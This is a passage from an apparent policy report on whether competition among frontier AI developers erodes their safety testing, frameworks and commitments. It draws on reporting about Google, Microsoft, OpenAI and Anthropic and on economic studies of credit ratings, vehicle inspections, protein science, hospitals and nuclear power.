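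Who bears the harm also matters. In Tsoy's model, a new liability for the provider increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Moving an existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. In Gan's and Tan's models, companies lose everything or a great deal in a catastrophe, but so do their competitors. The public loses too, but Gan's common rule leaves out those losses because it maximises only the developers' joint payoff. Counting them would be a reason for a stricter rule.

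The effect of a new developer also depends on where its resources come from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, so a newcomer leaves every developer with less to spend on safety. A newcomer that brings its own resources, as Microsoft and Google largely do, does not reduce what existing developers have, but it gives the industry as a whole more resources for racing.

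In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power that a developer gives to safety, not the amount. A developer that gives 5% of its processors to safety learns no more than one with a tenth as many processors that also gives 5%. The model therefore can't represent the extra safety work that a rich newcomer might pay for. If larger budgets produce better safety research, the model overstates the danger from large developers. But if the hard problems need time more than money, extra processors would mainly shorten the time available to solve them.

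## What competition has done to safety work at AI developers

Reporters, employees and outside testers have described how several developers changed their safety work as competition grew. This evidence doesn't depend on modeling assumptions, but it is patchy, and much of it comes from anonymous staff. It begins in the weeks after ChatGPT's release.

### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

Google had been cautious about chatbots for years. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report from April 2023. Google staff also gave business reasons for this caution in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. They said a chatbot that gives a single answer could make the company liable for mistakes and would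 leave less room for advertisements.

In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". According to another Times report, which Deccan Herald carried in January 2023, the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. In an internal presentation, Google listed accuracy and safety as priorities for a chatbot version of search. It set a "lower bar" for other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google also proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing possible harms, and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

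Jen Gennai, who led the Google group that reviewed new products against the company's AI principles, told her staff that month that some compromises might be necessary. Children's safety still required a score of 100%, she said, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, also describes employees' tests of Bard, Google's chatbot. One employee wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed.

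In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She also said that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that senior leaders had made the final decision. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Verdict reported that Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later testified in the company's defence that a court couldn't conclude it had "rushed" Bard to beat Microsoft. That is hard to accept given the presentation and the employees' accounts.

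At Microsoft, ethicists and other staff had objected about ten months before Google's reviewers did. They warned that a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Chief executive Satya Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups, and it laid off the rest in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who ran responsible AI at Microsoft, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. A Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

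The dates show that the two companies had different reasons to hurry. Microsoft made its decision and broke up the ethics team before ChatGPT existed, so it was pursuing an opportunity, not responding to ChatGPT. Google changed its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its models can't have improved much in that time, and no new developer had entered. But a rival had shown that the public would accept an imperfect chatbot, and that threatened Google's search business, worth $149 billion. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

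Competition also weakened a review process that was not strong to begin with. Google had pushed out Gebru and her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, by February 2021, and two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. Some staff thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The objections mostly concerned falsehoods, bias and emotional dependence, so these cases show how the companies treated inconvenient reviewers, but not how they would treat evidence that a model could help build a weapon.

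### Shorter tests and late reports

By 2025, developers were testing for more serious dangers, sometimes very quickly. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Eight people familiar with the tests also described fewer resources and less thorough work to the newspaper (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called the change "reckless" (quoted in City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

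The comparison with GPT-4's six months exaggerates the change somewhat. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent that time on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, so the period included fixing the model as well as testing it. But OpenAI's outside testers were also short of time. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR described the evaluation as brief, said it had used only simple supporting software, and expected the model to score higher with more effort.

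Testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. If a model fails for three days to design part of a weapon, they may simply not have found the right approach, whereas a success on the second day would already tell them something important. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), longer access gives more assurance but needs more supervision and may delay the release. Staff also need time to consider the results. Before some past releases they had only hours or days to do so, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological dangers.

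AI developers have sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a summary of its tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report of its own, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. A report published after a release can still inform later rules, but no one can use it to argue for delaying that release.

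According to City AM, OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Of these, only xAI had entered the field since GPT-4. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and each was a smaller step from the last, which could justify shorter tests even without rivals. The anonymous testers disagreed, and one thought more capable models called for more caution.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

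Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, describes these frameworks as similar in approach but different in important details, such as how often companies test and whether they commit to pausing development or deleting a model. The previous year's edition concluded that competitive pressure may lead companies to give risk management a lower priority, though this was a judgement about incentives rather than a measured effect.

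Several frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards because of what other developers do.

| Developer | What triggers the clause | What the developer may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (October 2024) | Another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
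| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own | None specified |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own required safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it adds little risk, and remain more protective than the rival |

Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its safety protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's clause about competitors is narrower because the company promises to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally capable model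 could make Meta's own look less dangerous.

The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company prevents little harm by refusing the same questions. Risk specialists call the danger a model adds to what already exists its marginal risk. But each release changes the baseline for the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises undetected. If existing models create a 1% chance of a disaster and each company's rule lets a release add half a percentage point, ten releases could raise the chance to 6% without any company breaking its rule.

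A company might even count risks that its rivals haven't yet created. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that each developer could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits this effect. If a group of developers all made and kept the same promise, none of them could be the first to lower its safeguards, so a decline could only start with a developer outside the group. Each additional developer near the frontier is another company that could start one, so these clauses are one of the few places where the number of developers matters directly. When the frameworks were published, the clauses were permissions, so a clause that a company never uses doesn't make it less safe.

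### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the best-known unilateral commitment in the industry and then withdrew it. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 policy removed this requirement. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

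Two narrower promises to delay replaced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies them to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

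A single careless competitor close behind therefore releases Anthropic from both promises. The promise to match other companies' precautions also becomes less likely to apply as the number of developers grows, because it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it delayed some training in 2026, but the policy doesn't require it to.

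Besides competition, Anthropic had cited ambiguous test results and the need for a level of security that no company could achieve alone. Biology was the clearest example of ambiguous results. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

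A company with no rivals would face the same difficulties, but it could wait for better tests and security. More capable models require a longer pause, and close rivals make each month of it more damaging to the company. By 2026 models had become more capable and rivals had become closer, and either change could have made the old commitment harder to keep.

### Changes to the frameworks

Anthropic's revision was unusually large, but other developers have weakened their frameworks too. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a commitment as weakened if, for example, the company narrowed its scope or changed "must" to "may". About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding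 section.

| Developer | Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI | Beta to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
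| Microsoft | First version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Companies announced weaker commitments less clearly than stronger ones. Readers of companies' published accounts of their changes could not have clearly identified 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and the new text referred only to "historical rates".

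Weakening a written safety policy doesn't always make a developer's practice less safe. In 2024 Anthropic began requiring a comprehensive assessment every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Zhu's count also depends on his decision to treat changes that both strengthened and weakened a policy as weakenings, though excluding them lowers the share of weakenings only to 70%. He used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification and was the only person to check it by hand.

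His figures also show little sign that the trend worsened as the race intensified. In revisions up to the end of 2025, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in revisions since then. The sample is small, and the first frameworks may have contained promises that no company could have kept for long, even without competitors.

### Evidence of more safety work

Developers also do safety work they did not do in 2022. At that time, no leading company had published a framework for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT with little more than a short announcement. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it published a long report on its tests. An internal safety group had reviewed the results and concluded that neither model had reached the "High" level in any category of danger. To meet its own policy, Anthropic developed filters for questions about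 biological and chemical weapons and activated them in May 2025. Other companies have since adopted similar filters.

Some of this progress probably came from competition, since Anthropic published its framework partly to put pressure on other developers. Some also came from laws in the European Union and California, which now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Companies might publish less without these requirements.

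A few companies have reported larger safety teams. Microsoft said in 2024 that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of very advanced AI reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in total. These self-reported figures use different definitions, and neither company said how fast the rest of its AI staff had grown, so safety staff could have become a larger or smaller share of the total.

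Developers have also held back models while facing competition. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first openly downloadable language model in years for more safety tests, even though Chinese companies were releasing strong models of that kind. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that defend computer systems before making a model of that ability public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses this decision as a game between defenders and attackers. A public release gives both sides the new model at once, while an early release to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind and gives defenders time to protect their systems.

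Holding back a release may protect the public from a particular model, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the company can use the unreleased model to build the next one. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected them to release such models. One participant called internal use "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information.

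### An experiment with two players

Company records can't show what a developer would have done without its rivals, but researchers can control the competition in an experiment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants and asked them to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but increased the risk of a setback if they won or tied. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each additional round.

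The versions of the game differed only in the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A player reached the maximum by always choosing the unsafe option. In the 60% version, a player who chose it half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback after winning or tying.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered before collecting the data. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%. People who took more risks in a separate test were not significantly more likely to choose unsafe development.

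The findings in the title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after these disappointing results. Using 2,888 decisions by 338 people, they found that a player was more likely to choose the unsafe option if the opponent had just done so. In their fullest model, the odds nearly doubled. There is weaker evidence that players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. A lead did not make players more careful if they had just chosen the unsafe option.

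It is therefore safer to conclude that players copied each other than that falling behind made them reckless. The two explanations are hard to separate here because a player falls behind only when the opponent has made more unsafe choices. Copying is relevant to the frameworks because a clause that lets a developer respond to a rival's weaker safeguards makes the same behaviour formal policy.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding a developer, because every race had exactly two players. The players also had no safety teams, regulators or customers, and they risked only their own rewards, whereas a careless AI developer endangers other people. Comparing races of two, three and five players under otherwise identical rules would address the question much more directly.

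### One more developer or higher stakes

Between 2022 and 2026 the number of frontier developers rose, but their models also became more capable and could earn more money, so any of these changes could explain a shorter safety test in 2025. Google's behaviour in December 2022 is the clearest case in which competition made a difference on its own, because its standards changed so quickly. But the pressure came from an existing rival that had become more threatening, so the case is good evidence about the effects of speed and commercial stakes but poor evidence about the effect of the number of developers.

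To isolate the effect of a new developer, researchers would need to know how long each company tested similar models before and after the newcomer entered the market. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks companies to publish an estimate of how long their safety teams had to consider test results. With several years of these figures, researchers could check whether testing time fell for all developers when a strong newcomer arrived, or mainly for those at risk of losing customers to it.

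Spending on safety is even harder to compare. No developer publishes regular figures for the staff, computing power and money it devotes to safety, and companies would have to agree on what counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, for example, but it also makes the model easier to sell. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, said in 2023 that researchers building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to 1, according to Insurance Journal. A single estimate for the whole field can't show how any company responded to a new rival.

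A developer could do more safety work while devoting a smaller share of its computing power to it. If it increased safety work from 10 units of computing power to 60 while its total rose from 100 to 2,000, safety work would grow sixfold but its share would fall from 10% to 3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the dangers grew more than sixfold.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

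## What new competitors did to safety and quality in other industries

Nobody can observe the same AI developers both with and without a new rival. Economists have come closer to that comparison in other industries by studying cases where a competitor grew in only some markets or a reform changed the rules for only part of an industry. Competition lowered standards in some cases and raised them or left them unchanged in others. The effect depended heavily on whether buyers could judge quality, who was harmed when it was poor, and whether a regulator enforced a minimum standard.

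### Customers who want a lenient answer

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D for default. Many investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, which are rated BBB− or better. Investors want accurate ratings, but the agency's customer is usually the company issuing the bonds, which wants a high rating.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated bond ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, grew into a serious rival. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences between industries to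 test how Moody's and S&P responded.

Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. Comparing each firm only with itself and controlling for its finances lowered the figure to one in nine, which was only marginally statistically significant. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, firms below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

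Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a good reputation became less valuable. An agency that inflates a rating pleases a customer now but risks losing business later, and it has less to lose if a third competitor has already reduced its future profits. Mistakes also take years to show, because many bonds mature a decade or more after their first rating. The researchers found that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which counts against the alternative explanation that defaults there were harder to predict.

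The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for industry characteristics that researchers can't observe directly. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government bonds from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win customers.

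Becker and Milbourn also point to markets where competition helped. One study found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. Another found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong.

Vehicle inspections create a similar conflict of interest, because drivers want to pass and their neighbours want clean air. New York licenses private garages to test exhaust systems and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by offering discounts. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 stations. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by just under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional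 rival turned roughly one in every hundred failures into a pass.

Cheating is the most likely reason. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among ordinary stations, almost all of the effect came from cars of model year 2000 or earlier, whose testing rules made faults easier to hide.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations led the decline in standards, but their estimates support this only in crowded areas. New stations responded about four times as strongly as established ones to each additional rival, but a new station with no rivals nearby was stricter than an established one by almost a full percentage point. By these figures, new stations were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and the average was 1.6.

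Chile offers a clearer test because its government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each town. Between 2015 and 2024 it let additional competitors into 13 markets. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) follows the same vehicles at the same stations before and after, with 49 other markets for comparison. The existing stations' overall pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate on the exhaust test alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so they rejected about half as many polluting vehicles as before. The increase began about six months before the new station opened, when existing stations already knew a rival was coming. The estimates are smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's own long-term trend.

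Pass rates rose sharply when the number of companies went from one to two, and later entrants added little. This could explain the tiny effect in New York, where most stations already had competitors nearby. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found virtually no effect.

In Chile, fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered, although the estimate is imprecise and the effect fades after two years. Road accidents did not increase, even though stations also passed more vehicles on the safety test. Drivers have a personal reason to repair bad brakes after an undeserved pass, because they could be hurt themselves. They have much less reason to repair a dirty exhaust, which mostly harms other people.

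These markets all had regulators. Chilean officials made unannounced weekly visits and could end a company's right to operate. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010. According to *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022), Sweden designed its inspection market to discourage leniency. An earlier version (Habte and Holm, 2017), which used 22.5 million tests, nevertheless found more leniency in highly competitive areas.

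A minimum standard does little good if companies can fall below it unnoticed. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked stronger competition between carmakers with more of this kind of cheating.

### Scientists who race to publish first

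Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on measures such as how much detail the experiment could resolve. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to study whether competition makes scientists careless.

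They first estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, using facts researchers would have known at the time, such as the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th. The more important proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams solved their structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

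Quality might fall with importance because important proteins are harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups had little interest in publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the others. The quality of their structures fell less steeply with importance, as expected if racing was part of the cause. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Scientists who believed their project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This supports a causal link, although survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour in a laboratory.

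Scientists rushed even though second place was worth a good deal. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though winners received more attention.

Later teams usually corrected the poor work, and redoing the important structures recovered most of the lost quality. But redoing a typical structure costs about $120,000, more than it would have cost the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971.

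### Businesses that lose money when quality is poor

Competition between hospitals in England has had opposite effects at different times. In the 1990s, the National Health Service let hospitals compete for contracts on price as well as quality. Carol Propper and colleagues found that in competitive areas, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died. Buyers could easily see waiting times, but death rates were not yet public.

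A 2006 reform let patients choose their hospital and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by offering better care or shorter waits. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that heart-attack deaths fell more where hospitals had more competitors. Critics questioned the link because people having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital. The researchers use these deaths as a sign of general quality for that reason, since an ambulance normally takes the patient to a nearby hospital and hospitals can't easily select the healthier cases.

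Fixed prices were not enough to protect the quality of inspections at New York's garages because drivers benefit from a dishonest pass, unlike patients, who suffer from a poor operation.

American nuclear power is a test of how commercial pressure affects safety in an industry where an accident could harm thousands of people. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the country's reactors and could charge customers enough to cover their costs, so an idle reactor cost its owner little. Then many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't and found that safety had improved at the ones that were sold.

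The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, exposed their workers to less radiation, and produced substantially more electricity. Hausman attributes the gains in both safety and output to the cost of an outage. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so at market prices each day of operation brings a large profit, and a safety failure that closes the plant for months is very expensive. This incentive depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules or at a plant near closure, whose owner may not think repairs are worth the money.

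Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, replicated the analysis after correcting what they regarded as problems with the data and method for counting unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms in the same journal. The evidence is now stronger that market pressure did not visibly damage safety than that it improved safety.

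The American experience may not apply elsewhere either. Benson (2019) found in *Unbundling the Atom* that similar reforms had widely varying effects on reactor reliability in different countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but Hausman's explanation depends on the two improving together.

### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

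| Case | Could the paying customer see quality? | Who bore most of the harm? | Was there an enforced minimum? | Effect of competition or market pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate credit ratings | Only after years, and the customer preferred a high rating | Investors | Not for accuracy | Less accurate ratings, though disputed |
| Vehicle inspections | Yes, but the customer wanted to pass | The public, through dirty air | Yes, but stations could evade it | More undeserved passes |
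| Protein structures | Mostly after publication | Later researchers and their funders | No | Faster and poorer work |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times, but not death rates | Patients | Partly | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | To some extent | Patients | Yes, with fixed prices | Fewer deaths |
| American nuclear plants | No | Owners for outages, the public for a disaster | Yes, with power to shut plants | No visible damage, perhaps fewer incidents |

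Structural biology is the closest match for the race between AI developers, because in both fields people gain by finishing first and outsiders can judge the work properly only afterwards. Scientists competed most over the most important proteins and took the least care with them. If the same is true of AI, developers would rush most on the capabilities that promise the greatest rewards, which may also be the most dangerous. The comparison fails once a mistake is made, because another team can redo a poor protein structure for $120,000, but it may be impossible to undo the release of a model that helps someone make a weapon.

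The evidence from ratings and vehicle inspections applies less to AI developers than to the companies that might test their models. A developer that pays for an audit would like a favourable report, and the public would bear much of the harm from a false one. If a law required audits and let each developer choose its auditor, new auditing companies could compete by being lenient, even if there were few developers. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each inspection market to one company, or assigning drivers to stations and making it costly to switch. A government could similarly assign auditors to developers.

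Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that its worst accidents are so large that no owner could pay for one. But nuclear technology was mature, and an operator gained nothing by reaching the next design before its rivals. If a regulator could take an unsafe model off the market, that threat could give AI developers a reason for care similar to the one that the threat of a shutdown gave nuclear operators, though it would matter less for models they don't release.

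The cases also support different conclusions about how the number of competitors matters. In Chile the first rival did most of the damage, a pattern also found in the simplest race models. Several companies were already building frontier models when Microsoft and Google increased their commitment in 2023, so if the Chilean pattern held, the further effect would be small. The credit-rating study is a better comparison for 2023. Fitch had existed since 1913 and grew partly by buying other agencies, so competition increased even as mergers reduced the number of companies. Moody's and S&P were responding to an existing rival that had grown stronger, much as OpenAI had to respond to Google.

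None of these studies isolates the effect of a newcomer's wealth. The new garages in New York were fragile businesses, and 40% stopped inspecting cars within a year. Microsoft can lose money on AI for years without closing, so it has less need to win customers by any means available. Its managers may still cut precautions for other reasons, such as protecting a more profitable product.

The researchers could also only measure failures that happen often enough to count. Hausman had no direct measure of the risk of a nuclear disaster and assumed that it rises and falls with smaller incidents such as fires. The same assumption would be riskier for AI, because a developer can make a chatbot's everyday answers more accurate while doing nothing to protect the model from theft.

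## Large corporations and independent labs compared

Part of Habryka's complaint in 2023 was that Microsoft and Google were less careful than the labs then in the lead. The Economist's columnist thought large companies would be more careful, because they had more to lose. Both were comparing very large companies with labs that were close to start-ups, and that comparison is out of date. OpenAI had a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT, and Anthropic had fewer. Anthropic now has 5,300, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

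The large corporations and the independent labs still differ in two ways. Google, Microsoft and Meta earn most of their money outside AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of theirs from it. The two independent labs also adopted unusual legal structures that, at least in principle, let someone put safety ahead of profit. Comparing the two groups can test whether either difference makes a company more careful, but it is little help in judging the effect of size.

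### Who can overrule the chief executive

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive decides when a product is ready. A safety team advises the chief executive. To stop a release that the chief executive wants, someone needs a formal veto or power over the chief executive's job.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who could stop a release | Main income outside AI models |
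|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through special shares | Executives | Advertising and cloud services (total revenue over $400 billion in 2025) |
| Microsoft | Ordinary shareholders | Executives, advised by internal reviewers | Software and cloud services (about $280 billion in the 2025 financial year) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through special shares | Executives | Advertising (about $200 billion in 2025) |
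| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Executives, or the foundation's safety committee | Almost none |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven seats), co-founders (effectively the other three) | Executives, or the board | Almost none |

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each have a class of shares with ten votes each instead of one, and the founders hold most of those shares. Page and Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, although he owns only about an eighth of the company. Other shareholders can't outvote them, so the founders can ignore investors who want faster profits.

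They can also ignore investors who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Meta had spent years resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Zuckerberg's votes alone could have defeated any proposal they made.

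Microsoft gives every share one vote and has no controlling owner. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, answers to a board that large investment funds could replace. This makes him more accountable, but it doesn't necessarily make Microsoft more careful, because those funds mostly want returns.

### How internal reviews have worked

Microsoft has some of the most detailed internal rules. The 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard requires teams to assess possible harms before release and to send sensitive projects, such as those that could injure people or affect their legal rights, to a central office. That June, Microsoft announced it would withdraw tools meant to read emotions from people's faces. Those tools were a tiny part of its business, so withdrawing them was only a mild test of the rules.

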